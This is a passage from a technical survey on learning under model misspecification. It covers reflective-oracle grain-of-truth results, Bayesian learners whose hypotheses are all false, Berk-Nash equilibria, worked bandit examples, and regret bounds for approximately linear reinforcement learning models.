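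Work since 2025 has done more to extend the framework than to remove these drawbacks. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the 2016 solution. Wyeth describes the new version as a further formalisation in *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*. The abstract for a University of Waterloo doctoral seminar, *Grain of Truth Problem for Bayesian Game Theory and Reinforcement Learning*, lists convergence in the sense of Kalai and Lehrer when the players know the repeated game, and convergence through Thompson sampling when they don't. It also lists an application to policies that predict their own behaviour instead of planning.

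Such a policy needs a grain of truth about itself. Self-AIXI, one learner of this type, keeps a mixture of hypotheses about which policy it is following. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that existing results for Self-AIXI hold only if these self-predictions converge to its actual policy, which requires that policy to be in the mixture. Reflective oracles can meet this requirement, as can the "reflective universal inductor", a new variant that the paper introduces. Even then, Self-AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. It models its own choices but not the hardware that computes them, or how the world could affect that hardware.

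For prediction, reflective oracles bring a clearer gain. Kusum returns to the question that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane left open in 2011 and answers it for a version of Solomonoff's predictor that uses a reflective oracle. Suppose a computable rule gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1, and that at some places the bounds are 0 and 1, so that the rule leaves the bit entirely open. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the predictor's probability and the permitted interval in round $t$. Then for every data source that obeys the rule, computable or not,

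$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\Big]\le (K+C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds and $C$ is a constant. The total error is finite, so the predictions approach the permitted intervals with probability 1. If $K+C$ were 100 bits, the predictor would be off by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,500 rounds on average, over the whole infinite sequence. Even bits that copy their predecessors are covered, and so are even bits that are 0 with probability 0.8.

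The proof uses a patched hypothesis, which copies the predictor's forecast but moves it to the nearest permitted value whenever it falls outside the permitted interval. The predictor can never do much worse than any hypothesis in its class. If the patched hypothesis is in the class, the predictor can't do much worse than that hypothesis, so its violations of the rule must die out. With a reflective oracle, the patched hypothesis is in the class because hypotheses can use the predictor's forecasts. The argument fails for Solomonoff's ordinary predictor because none of its hypotheses can compute its forecasts, and Kusum leaves the 2011 question open for that version.

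The theorem applies to a predictor whose forecasts don't affect the data it will see, so it doesn't cover the dogmatic prior. For players who act on each other, Kosoy and Pathak write that the grain of truth problem "remains open despite some recent progress using reflective oracles".

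## What a Bayesian learner does when every hypothesis is false

When a learner has no grain of truth, meaning that all its hypotheses are wrong, Bayes' rule still shifts weight towards the ones that predicted the observations better. Statisticians have known the long-run outcome for a passive observer since the 1960s.

### The closest false hypothesis

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a true distribution $q$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to a hypothesis $h$ is

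$$D(q\,\|\,h)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{h(y)}.$$

This is the average gap between an observation's log-probability under $q$ and under $h$. It is zero only if the two distributions agree, and infinite if $h$ gives no probability to something that can happen. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Each observation $y$ changes the log-odds of hypothesis $h_1$ against $h_2$ by $\ln(h_1(y)/h_2(y))$. On average, this change equals $D(q\|h_2)-D(q\|h_1)$, so the log-odds grow steadily in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 30% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Their divergences are about 0.087 and 0.020 nats. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds are about 800 to 1 in favour of the 60% hypothesis, so the learner is nearly certain that the fair coin is biased towards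 heads.

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses that may have more than one member. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) gave a modern version for very large classes, where the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses that, among those the prior supports, have the smallest divergence from the true distribution.

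The posterior weights on the hypotheses in Berk's set need not converge. If the coin is fair and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 30% of the time and 70% of the time, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on the second hypothesis by 7/3 and each tail multiplies them by 3/7, so the log-odds follow a random walk. The learner will switch infinitely often between being almost sure of one hypothesis and almost sure of the other. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point.

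Without independent draws, the data may have no stable frequency for a learner to approach, as with the doubling blocks of heads and tails in the previous section. Even with independent draws, the closest hypothesis predicts best but may still recommend a poor action. The larger difficulty is that a learner's actions affect the distribution its data come from.

### Three arms and two false hypotheses

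In a constructed example, a learner faces three slot-machine arms, each of which pays 1 or 0, and considers two hypotheses about the probability of a payout.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Truth | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The best policy is to pull C every time. Let $p$ be the learner's weight on hypothesis 1. The learner values A at $0.3+0.3p$ and B at $0.6-0.3p$. These values add up to 0.9, so one of them is always at least 0.45. C is worth 0.4 under both hypotheses, so the learner never pulls it.

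When hypothesis 1 has more weight, the learner pulls A. A payout doubles the odds on hypothesis 1, because $0.6/0.3=2$, and a miss multiplies them by $0.4/0.7=4/7$. A really pays 30% of the time, so the average change in the log-odds is

$$0.3\ln 2+0.7\ln\tfrac{4}{7}\approx-0.18$$

nats per pull. The evidence therefore drifts towards hypothesis 2. Once that hypothesis leads, the learner switches to B, which also pays only 30% of the time, and the log-odds drift back at the same rate. From even odds, for example, a miss on A leaves odds of 4 to 7 against hypothesis 1. The learner turns to B, and a miss there makes the odds exactly even again.

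This continues indefinitely, with the learner averaging a reward of 0.3 per round when C would give 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds it gets about 3,000 instead of 4,000, a regret of 1,000. Pulling arms at random would have earned about 3,333.

The data are strong evidence against both hypotheses. Suppose the learner pulls A and B 100 times each and gets 30 payouts from each. The results from A are about 100 million times less probable under hypothesis 1 than under the truth, and the results from B are equally improbable under hypothesis 2. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the evidence against one cancels the evidence against the other, and $p$ returns to its starting value. As Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) point out in *Which misspecifications persist*, a purely Bayesian agent can never give positive probability to a process outside the support of its model.

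This learner is a model-and-plan agent. If either of its hypotheses were true, pulls of A and B would both favour that hypothesis on average, and the learner's total regret would be guaranteed to stay bounded. Both hypotheses are false for this slot machine, however, and the learner is not an effective agent for it.

The same behavior occurs across a range of true payout rates. On average, pulling A yields evidence against hypothesis 1 whenever A's true payout rate is below about 0.447, and the same goes for B and hypothesis 2. If both true rates are below 0.4, C is the best arm, but the learner keeps switching between A and B.

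### Why exploring more does not help

The learner so far maximises its immediate reward, but a Bayes-optimal learner that plans over any number of rounds would also avoid C. Both hypotheses make the same prediction about C, so pulling it gives no evidence for one over the other. The learner expects more immediate reward from the better-looking of A and B, and pulling that arm also gives it some information.

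Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, pulls A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. It never pulls C, because C isn't the best arm under either hypothesis. The average change in the log-odds is now $0.18(1-2p)$, so $p$ tends to move towards one half.

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what Thompson sampling does with two arms and two hypotheses. They work out the case of normally distributed rewards in detail and argue that the classification holds more generally under mild conditions. When the hypotheses recommend different arms, the outcome depends on which hypothesis each arm's data favour:

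- If one hypothesis fits better on both arms, the learner settles on it.
- If each hypothesis fits better on the arm it recommends, the learner settles on one of them, depending on early luck. It may then pull the worse arm forever.
- If each hypothesis fits worse on the arm it recommends, the posterior never settles. Its distribution converges to a fixed spread over intermediate beliefs, and the learner goes on pulling both arms. Dai and colleagues call this case "self-defeating".

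The three-arm learner is self-defeating, because it never pulls C and the other two arms produce this pattern. Dai and colleagues note that the directions of drift depend on the truth and the hypotheses, not on the decision rule. A greedy rule, or one that samples several hypotheses and takes a majority vote, changes how often the learner pulls each arm at a given belief, but not which hypothesis each arm's results support.

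Suppose the learner now pulls a random arm in 10% of rounds. It will pull C about once in 30 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds it will have a good estimate of C's payout rate. But both hypotheses correctly predicted that rate to be 0.4, so the odds don't change and either A or B still looks better than C. The regret falls from 1,000 to about 967, only because some of the random pulls land on C.

A learner that estimates each arm separately avoids this problem, because poor results from A lower its estimate for A without changing its estimate for B. If it keeps testing all the arms, as the tester did in the two-armed bandit, its averages approach 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and it ends up pulling C in nearly every round. Its regret is sublinear here and would also be sublinear if hypothesis 1 or 2 were true. The 1,000-unit loss therefore resulted from the Bayesian learner's algorithm, not from a limit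 that applies to every algorithm.

This learner succeeds because its class contains the truth. (A partial model that predicts only C's payout could also lead the learner to C.) But it can't use results from one arm to learn about another. With three arms this hardly matters, but a robot that treated every position in a building as a separate problem would take far too long to learn anything.

Separate beliefs can also go wrong if the prior is bad enough. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), Thompson sampling explores too little when its prior gives the best action too low a probability of being best. In the worst case, its regret per round then does not shrink to zero. The usual guarantees avoid this by assuming diffuse priors. The paper's method replaces an explicit prior with a learned model that generates the missing data, and its regret bound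 includes a penalty for errors in that model. This penalty does not shrink with time, and earlier work on the version without contexts found that such a penalty is unavoidable in general.

### Equilibria between beliefs and behaviour

In the three-arm example, the learner's behaviour determines which hypothesis is closest to the data. If the learner pulls A in a fraction $\alpha$ of rounds and B in the rest, the average divergence is $0.18\alpha$ for hypothesis 1 and $0.18(1-\alpha)$ for hypothesis 2. Hypothesis 2 is therefore closer when the learner pulls A more often than B, but under hypothesis 2 the best arm is B.

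Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, built a general theory on this dependence. Let a strategy $\sigma$ take action $x$ with probability $\sigma(x)$, let $Q(\cdot|x)$ be the true distribution of outcomes after $x$, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot|x)$ be the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$. For a single learner without private signals, the weighted divergence is

$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x\sigma(x)\,D\big(Q(\cdot|x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot|x)\big).$$

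A strategy $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that puts all its weight on hypotheses that minimise $K(\sigma,\cdot)$. Actions the learner never takes don't contribute to $K$, so its beliefs about them can be badly wrong. The only equilibrium in the three-arm example is to pull A and B half the time each and to give the hypotheses equal weight. Always pulling C isn't an equilibrium, even though its results would contradict neither hypothesis, because no belief makes C the best choice.

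Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many states, actions and outcomes. Their main theorem is that if a learner's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the learner updates by Bayes' rule, believes its environment is stationary and maximises its current reward. It also assumes small random shocks to the rewards, which ensure that the learner's behaviour changes smoothly with its beliefs. A version for learners that plan ahead requires "weak identification", which means that all the closest hypotheses make the same predictions about the outcomes of the actions the learner takes.

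The theorem also needs conditions on the hypotheses. They must form a closed and bounded set, and their predictions must vary continuously. Any hypothesis that gives a possible outcome zero probability must also have others arbitrarily close to it that give that outcome positive probability. Esponda and Pouzo give an example with two hypotheses in which this last condition fails. Action L succeeds a quarter of the time and action R three quarters of the time. The first hypothesis is right about R but gives L no chance of success. The second is right about L but puts R's success rate at one quarter. The payoffs make L optimal under the first hypothesis and R optimal under the second. A single success with L permanently eliminates the first hypothesis. The learner then always plays R, even though the results of R fit the first hypothesis better.

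A false model can be harmless in equilibrium. In one of their examples, a worker faces a progressive tax but believes that the marginal rate, the tax on an extra unit of income, is constant. If the worker fits a straight line to the tax bills, its slope equals the true expected marginal rate at the chosen level of effort. The best choice of effort depends on that rate, so the worker chooses optimally despite having the wrong tax schedule. A worker who instead assumes that tax is proportional to income mistakes the average rate for the marginal one and works too hard.

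Behaviour can also create the evidence for a false belief. In another example, adapted from Tversky and Kahneman, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The performances are independent of each other and of the instructor's comments, so a better performance usually follows a bad one and a worse performance usually follows a good one. An instructor who ignores this regression to the mean concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts, and so criticises too much.

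*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the concept to the standard setting of reinforcement learning, where actions also affect which state the learner faces next. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains that the weights in this setting come from how often the learner is in each state and takes each action in the long run. If a robot rarely enters a room, its errors about that room would therefore carry little weight.

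### Behaviour that never settles

Esponda and Pouzo's theorem does not guarantee that behaviour converges, and their pricing example suggests why it might not. A seller can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenue of 68 or 20. The seller assumes that sales follow a straight line $a-b\times\text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true average sales has $a=42$ and $b=4$, both outside the assumed ranges.

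If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line has $a=40$ and $b=3$. That line predicts earnings of 100 at a price of 10, so the seller raises its price. If it always charges 10, every line that fits predicts earnings above 53 at a price of 2, so it lowers its price again. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 one time in 36 and believes both prices are equally profitable. The mistake costs about 1.3 per period on average, or 2% of what the seller could earn, which is much less than in the three-arm example.

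Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studied a special case of this problem and showed that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can cycle between prices forever, because charging any one price produces data that make another look better.

Whether the learner cycles in this way depends on the direction of its error. Dai and colleagues analyse a seller that uses Thompson sampling and considers only two levels of demand. If the seller underestimates how strongly buyers react to price, sales at the high price are lower than either hypothesis predicts. This supports the low-demand hypothesis, under which the low price is better. Sales at the low price are then higher than either hypothesis predicts, which supports the high-demand hypothesis. For an intermediate range of true demand, the seller alternates between the two prices indefinitely.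 If the seller instead overestimates how strongly buyers react, it settles on one price, possibly the wrong one.

The outcome also depends on the seller having only two hypotheses. With a continuous range of demand levels and a seller that maximises expected profit, the same error leads to a stable equilibrium. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs and actions converge when both states and actions are continuous and one number can summarise the learner's beliefs. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, found that if a short-sighted learner's action frequencies converge and weak identification holds, the limiting frequencies form a Berk-Nash equilibrium, even if the actions themselves never settle. The three-arm example violates weak identification, because the two hypotheses fit equally well but disagree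 about both arms in use. Its action frequencies still approach the equilibrium of one half each, because otherwise the log-odds would drift in one direction.

A learner with many hypotheses is unlikely to keep considering all of them. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the directions of drift are random and symmetric, the probability that the drifts can balance across all $m$ hypotheses is $2^{1-m}$, or about 0.2% for ten hypotheses. The learner would usually discard most of its hypotheses, but it could still cycle among those that remain. Dai and colleagues give conditions that guarantee cycling and others that rule it out, but some cases meet neither, and their results don't cover continuous classes of hypotheses. They also report that Lanzani (2025) found that cycles can arise even in an agent that is aware its model may be misspecified.

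### When patience or learning makes things worse

In a correctly specified problem, more patience usually means better learning, because a patient learner is willing to pay for information. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active Learning with a Misspecified Prior*, studied a Bayesian learner whose prior gives no probability to the true state. The learner observes the reward of each action with some noise. They showed that a patient learner's beliefs may fail to converge in a problem where a myopic learner's beliefs do converge. (A myopic learner considers only its current reward.)

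A variant of the three-arm example has this property and shows that patience can also reduce reward. Let C give a reward with probability 0.5, both in reality and under the two hypotheses, and keep everything else the same. At even odds, a myopic learner values A and B at 0.45 each, so it pulls C. It learns nothing about the hypotheses from C, so it pulls C forever, which happens to be the best policy. If it starts out confident in hypothesis 1, it pulls A until the odds in favor of that hypothesis fall below 2 to 1, then switches to C permanently.

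A learner that is patient enough concludes that one of the other arms must yield 0.6. It expects to find out which one in a few dozen pulls and then gain an extra 0.1 in every later round. So it experiments with A and B, but its beliefs never settle on one of them, and it loses 0.2 per round for as long as it thinks the search is worthwhile.

Learning can also do harm even when it converges. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes an agent that is certain its ability is higher than it is, and so attributes disappointing results to something else. The agent acts on these mistaken beliefs, and its actions generate data that reinforce them.

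Suppose a manager's average output is $a+be-e^2/2$, where $a$ is her ability, $b$ is the quality of her team and $e$ is the amount of work she delegates. The best choice is $e=b$. The team's true quality is 10, and she starts by delegating the optimal amount, 10. But she is certain that her ability is 21 units higher than it is, so output falls 21 short of what she expects. She concludes that the team's quality is 7.9 and delegates only that much. The same gap in output, now spread over less delegated work, implies an even worse team. If she bases each estimate on results from her latest choice, her next estimates are about 7.3 and 7.1, and they converge to 7.

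Her output is then 4.5 units below the best possible. The shortfall was 2.2 units after her first revision and zero before she started learning. Her predictions now match her average results exactly, so comparing the two would not reveal her mistake unless she tried delegating a different amount. A similar check of the three-arm learner's payouts would soon show that both hypotheses were wrong.

### Tempered posteriors

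One proposed repair is to learn more slowly from each observation. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior:

$$\text{posterior}(\theta)\propto\text{prior}(\theta)\times\text{likelihood}(\theta)^{\eta}.$$

Ordinary Bayesian updating has $\eta=1$. At $\eta=0.5$, two observations count as much as one normally would.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) proposed this for a failure they found in ordinary linear regression. Their models assumed the same amount of noise at every data point, but in their simulations about half the points had no noise. The model class contained the true regression curve, which was also the closest to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Even so, the standard posterior put much of its weight on needlessly complex curves that predicted badly. A mixture of many bad curves can assign the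 data a higher probability than the best single curve does, and Bayes' rule then favors the mixture. With a small enough $\eta$, the posterior concentrated near the best curve. Their SafeBayes method chooses $\eta$ from the data by testing how well hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict the next observation.

Tempering therefore helps when the class contains a good hypothesis that the ordinary posterior does not concentrate on. Bervoets, Faure and Renou also identify a way a single misspecified learner can benefit from departing from Bayes' rule, though they work in Berk's setting.

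In the three-arm example, tempering multiplies every change in the log-odds by $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, a payout from A raises the odds on hypothesis 1 by 7% instead of doubling them, and the average drift falls from 0.18 to 0.018 nats per pull. The learner's beliefs swing less widely, but each arm's results still favour the hypothesis that recommends the other arm. At every value of $p$, A or B has an estimated value of at least 0.45, so no choice of $\eta$ will make the learner pull C, and it still loses 0.1 per round.

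## How much loss a modelling error causes

The three-arm learner lost 0.1 per round, but its hypotheses were badly wrong: each overstated one arm's payout rate by 0.3. One might hope that a nearly correct model gives nearly optimal behaviour. As a regret bound, the hope is

$$R_T\le S(T)+c\,\varepsilon\,T,$$

where $S(T)$ is sublinear, $\varepsilon$ measures the model's error and $c$ is a modest constant. The second term never disappears from the average loss, but with $c=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ it costs only 0.02 per round.

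If the learner already has an estimate of every action's reward, each within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and picks the action with the highest estimate, it loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per round. This is because it overestimates that action by at most $\varepsilon$ and underestimates the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. That is a reason to expect $c=2$, but in practice the learner has to pick its estimate from a large class using limited data, and a much worse estimate may fit the data as well as the good one.

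### Linear models and uniform error

Most of the exact results concern linear function approximation. Each action $a$ has a list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $\phi(a)$, and the learner predicts the reward as a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(a)$, with the same weights $\theta$ for every action. For example, a shop that describes each of a million products with 100 numbers learns 100 weights instead of a million separate average rewards. The features may come from the last layer of a neural network.

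The uniform error is the largest mistake that the best choice of weights makes on any action:

$$\varepsilon=\min_\theta\max_a|r(a)-\theta\cdot\phi(a)|,$$

where $r(a)$ is the true average reward. If $\varepsilon=0$, the problem is realizable. Without noise, the learner can then test $d$ actions with linearly independent features, solve $d$ equations for the weights, and predict every other reward exactly. A small uniform error is a strong condition, because the model must be accurate for every action and not just on average.

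### One rewarding action among a million

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that a problem can be impractically slow to learn even under this condition. The core of the argument can be illustrated by a bandit with a million actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. With no clues about which action is the right one, a learner needs about 500,000 tests on average to find it, whatever method it uses.

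Suppose each action is now described by a feature vector of length 1. In a space with enough dimensions, a million such vectors can all be nearly at right angles to each other. If $d\ge 8\ln(k)/\varepsilon^2$, there are $k$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions whose pairwise inner products are at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. For a million actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 11,000 features are enough. If $\theta$ equals the feature vector of the winning action, the model predicts exactly 1 for that action and between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ for every other action.

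The uniform error is therefore at most 0.1, whichever action is best. But the features are the same in every case, so the learner can't use them to identify the best action and still needs about 500,000 tests. If the reward were exactly linear, 11,000 would be enough.

Du and colleagues built the same problem into a sequence of decisions. The states form a binary tree, the learner goes left or right at each level, and one state at the bottom gives a reward of 1. A tree with 21 levels has about a million states at the bottom. Linear functions of suitable features approximate the value of every action under every policy. Yet if the approximation error is at least of order $\sqrt{H/d}$, where $H$ is the number of levels and $d$ is the number of features, the number of attempts the learner needs to find the reward grows exponentially with $H$. This is true even if the learner already knows where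 every action leads.

They proved a similar result for learners that approximate the environment's transition probabilities. It allows an error of $\varepsilon$ in the probability of each next state, which is a weak requirement when there are a million next states. The result does not rule out efficient learning when the model's whole distribution over next states is close to the true one, and earlier algorithms achieve this despite the remaining error.

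The result is worse for learners that search directly for a policy. They can need exponentially many attempts to find the optimal policy, even if a linear rule represents it exactly and separates the right action from the wrong one by a clear margin.

### What counts as a good representation

Du and colleagues argue that their example isn't pathological, because almost any random choice of features has the required property. In *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, Van Roy and Dong (2019) instead conclude from this that the features contain no information about the rewards, however small the error looks, because they can be generated without knowing anything about the rewards. A small error is easy to get with enough features, so it is informative only when it is small relative to the number of features.

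The effect of a modelling error depends on $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the error and $d$ is the number of features. The hard example requires $\varepsilon\sqrt d\ge\sqrt{8\ln k}$, where $k$ is the number of actions. For a million actions, this threshold is about 10.5. If $\varepsilon\sqrt d\le 0.01$, a learner can find an action within 0.25 of the best after at most $3d\ln(1+1/(d\varepsilon^2))$ tests, however many actions there are. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, that is about 2,800 tests. This learner keeps the set of all weights consistent with its observations and always tests the action whose predicted value varies most across that set.

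A wide gap remains between 0.01 and 10.5. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) covers the whole range by studying how large a loss the learner must accept. It shows that a learner can always get within $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ of the best action, up to a constant factor, with few tests, but that getting within a small multiple of $\varepsilon$ can require testing nearly every action.

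The method first chooses a small set of actions whose features point in directions different enough to estimate the weights well. A classical theorem on the design of experiments guarantees that about $4d\ln\ln d+16$ actions are enough. The learner tests these actions, fits the weights by least squares, and picks the action with the highest prediction.

The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from extrapolation. The learner predicts an untested action's reward as a weighted sum of the tested rewards, in which some weights may be negative. The absolute values of these weights can sum to as much as $\sqrt{2d}$. If every tested reward deviates from the linear model by $\varepsilon$, and each deviation has the same sign as its weight, the errors don't cancel. The prediction is then off by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$, plus another $\varepsilon$ for the untested action's own deviation.

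With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=100$, $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is 0.1, which gives only the scale of the loss. The constants in the proof raise the guaranteed bound to about 0.3, after roughly 630 tests. A tighter guarantee can take far more tests. With 1,000 features, about 7,700 tests are always enough to guarantee a loss of at most about $91\varepsilon$, but on some problems with enough actions, guaranteeing a loss below $2\varepsilon$ takes at least 18 trillion.

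The three results don't contradict each other. For a million actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they compare as follows.

| Result | Error level | What the learner can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ at least 10.5 | In the worst case, about 500,000 tests to find the one good action |
| Van Roy and Dong | $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ at most 0.01 | Within 0.25 of the best after at most about 28 tests per feature |
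| Lattimore and colleagues | Any | Within about $3\varepsilon\sqrt d$ of the best after about $4d\ln\ln d$ tests |

In the hard example, $3\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is above 30. No action can lose more than 1, so the guarantee in the last row is true there but useless.

The same factor appears in the regret. When the observed rewards are noisy, Lattimore and colleagues use a learner that works in phases of doubling length and drops actions that look clearly worse than the leader. Over $T$ rounds with $k$ actions, its regret is at most of order

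$$\sqrt{dT\ln(kT)}+\varepsilon\,T\sqrt d\,\ln T.$$

This has the form hoped for at the start, but $c$ is no longer a modest constant. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better while the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds. With a million actions, the lower bound is about a tenth of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round for roughly the first 500,000 rounds. Later, once a learner has had time to try every action, it could ignore the features.

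Suppose $\mathcal M$, the set of environments the learner may face, contains every reward function within $\varepsilon$ of linear. Then any algorithm would incur most of the loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so that part is not a fault of this one. Better features would still reduce the loss, so designers who could have supplied them are partly to blame.

### When decisions depend on later decisions

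Errors grow further when an action's value depends on what happens afterwards. Lattimore and colleagues also study a learner with a simulator, which can sample the outcome of any action in any state. They assume that linear functions approximate the value of every action under every policy to within $\varepsilon$. With discount factor $\gamma$, their learner finds a policy that loses at most a constant times

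$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is believed to be impossible to improve. For $\gamma=0.99$ it equals 10,000, while total discounted reward is at most 100. If the bound's constant were 1, a learner with 100 features would need value estimates accurate to within 0.0001, a millionth of their range, to guarantee a loss below 10.

A learner without a simulator usually estimates values backwards in time. In each step, called a Bellman update, it sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Even if a class of linear functions contains a good approximation of the true values, updating another function in the class can give a result that no function in the class matches. The learner then replaces the result with the closest function in the class, and the next update builds on that error.

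The inherent Bellman error measures how bad this can get:

$$\varepsilon_B=\max_\theta\min_{\theta'}\max_{s,a}\Big|\theta'\cdot\phi(s,a)-\mathbb E\big[r+\max_{a'}\theta\cdot\phi(s',a')\big]\Big|.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ ranges over the permitted weights. The formula measures the distance between an update and its best linear approximation, for the function whose update fits worst.

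The main positive result, from Zanette and colleagues' *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020), is that a learner can reach nearly optimal behaviour if the inherent Bellman error is low, though some loss proportional to the error remains. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) notes, citing their work, that this loss is unavoidable in general and affects even an oracle learner.

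Later bounds also include a loss from modelling error that grows linearly with time. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient* covers problems in which the random part of the world changes independently of the learner's actions. Its bound has one term that grows with the square root of the number of episodes and another that grows with the number of episodes times $\varepsilon_B$. The bound in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) has two terms that depend on $\varepsilon_B$, both linear in time. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) adds a fixed loss per step for bandits in which the available information changes from round to round.

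The loss can depend on the square of the error when the learner is penalised for moving away from a reference policy. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies this setting and counts the penalty as part of regret. In its regret bound, the term caused by modelling error is proportional to time multiplied by the squared error, so halving the error cuts that term to a quarter. However, the bound compares the learner with the best policy under the penalised objective, which may earn less reward than the best policy without the penalty.

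Low inherent Bellman error is a much stranger requirement than low uniform error. A class whose inherent Bellman error is zero is called Bellman complete. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, an essay on open problems in RL, objects that adding a single function can destroy completeness. Suppose all rewards are zero and the class contains only the zero function. Its Bellman update is also zero, so the class is complete. If we add a function that gives one later state a value of 1, its update assigns each action one step earlier the probability of leading to that state, and the class may contain no function close to this update.

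Widening the function class, the natural remedy for misspecification, can make matters worse here because it may raise the inherent Bellman error, even though it never increases the uniform error. According to the essay, nobody knows whether efficient online learning needs completeness, or whether it is enough for the class to contain the true value function in environments that are reasonably easy to explore.

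### How distributional shift multiplies the error

A learner can also lose far more than the limits require because its algorithm handles shift poorly. Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which the available actions change halfway through. The learner uses LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm that picks the action whose estimated reward plus uncertainty bonus is highest.

Suppose the permitted error is 0.01 and there are 100 million rounds without noise. In each of the first 50 million, the learner has only one available action, with features (0.01, 0) in odd rounds and (0, 0.01) in even rounds. The good linear model has weights of 0.5 and −0.5, so it predicts rewards of 0.005 in odd rounds and −0.005 in even rounds. The actual rewards are −0.005 and 0.005, which are within the permitted error. Least squares fits these data almost perfectly with weights of −0.5 and 0.5, which have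 the opposite signs to the good model's weights.

In the second half, the learner chooses between an action with features (2, 1) and a true reward of 0.5, and one with features (0, 0) and a reward of 0. It estimates the first action's reward at about −0.5. By now it has so much data that its uncertainty bonus is only about 0.42, too small to bring the estimate above zero, so it picks the second action. Because that action's features are both zero, its reward gives no information about the weights. The learner therefore makes the same choice until the end and loses 25 million units of reward, although every early prediction of the good linear model was within 0.01 of the truth.

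Lattimore and colleagues repair the algorithm by adding a second bonus, which covers the largest effect that errors of size $\varepsilon$ could have on the estimate. In this example, the repaired learner would pick the right action at once and lose nothing. The repair requires $\varepsilon$ as an input. If the designers could have supplied it, the loss of 25 million is a fault of the original algorithm.

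Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study more generally how error and shift combine. The function to be predicted stays the same, but test inputs may come from a different distribution than training inputs. An environment that changes its rules to hurt the learner is a harder case. The density ratio $C$ is the largest factor by which any input becomes more common at test time. They show that least squares can turn a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ into one of nearly $C\varepsilon^2$, even with unlimited data.

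Suppose a robot predicts its chance of getting through a passage, and 4% of its training data come from narrow passages. It has two candidate predictors. The first is off by 0.1 everywhere. The second is exactly right in wide passages but off by 0.49 in narrow ones. Their average squared errors in training are

$$0.1^2=0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.04\times0.49^2\approx0.0096.$$

Least squares therefore chooses the second predictor. If the robot then changes its route and meets only narrow passages, they become 25 times as common, so $C=25$. The second predictor's squared error rises from 0.0096 to 0.24, while the first's would have stayed at 0.01. More data from the old route would not have changed the choice.

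Amortila and colleagues avoid this with "disagreement-based regression". Their algorithm compares each pair of predictors only on inputs where the two differ by at least $3\varepsilon$:

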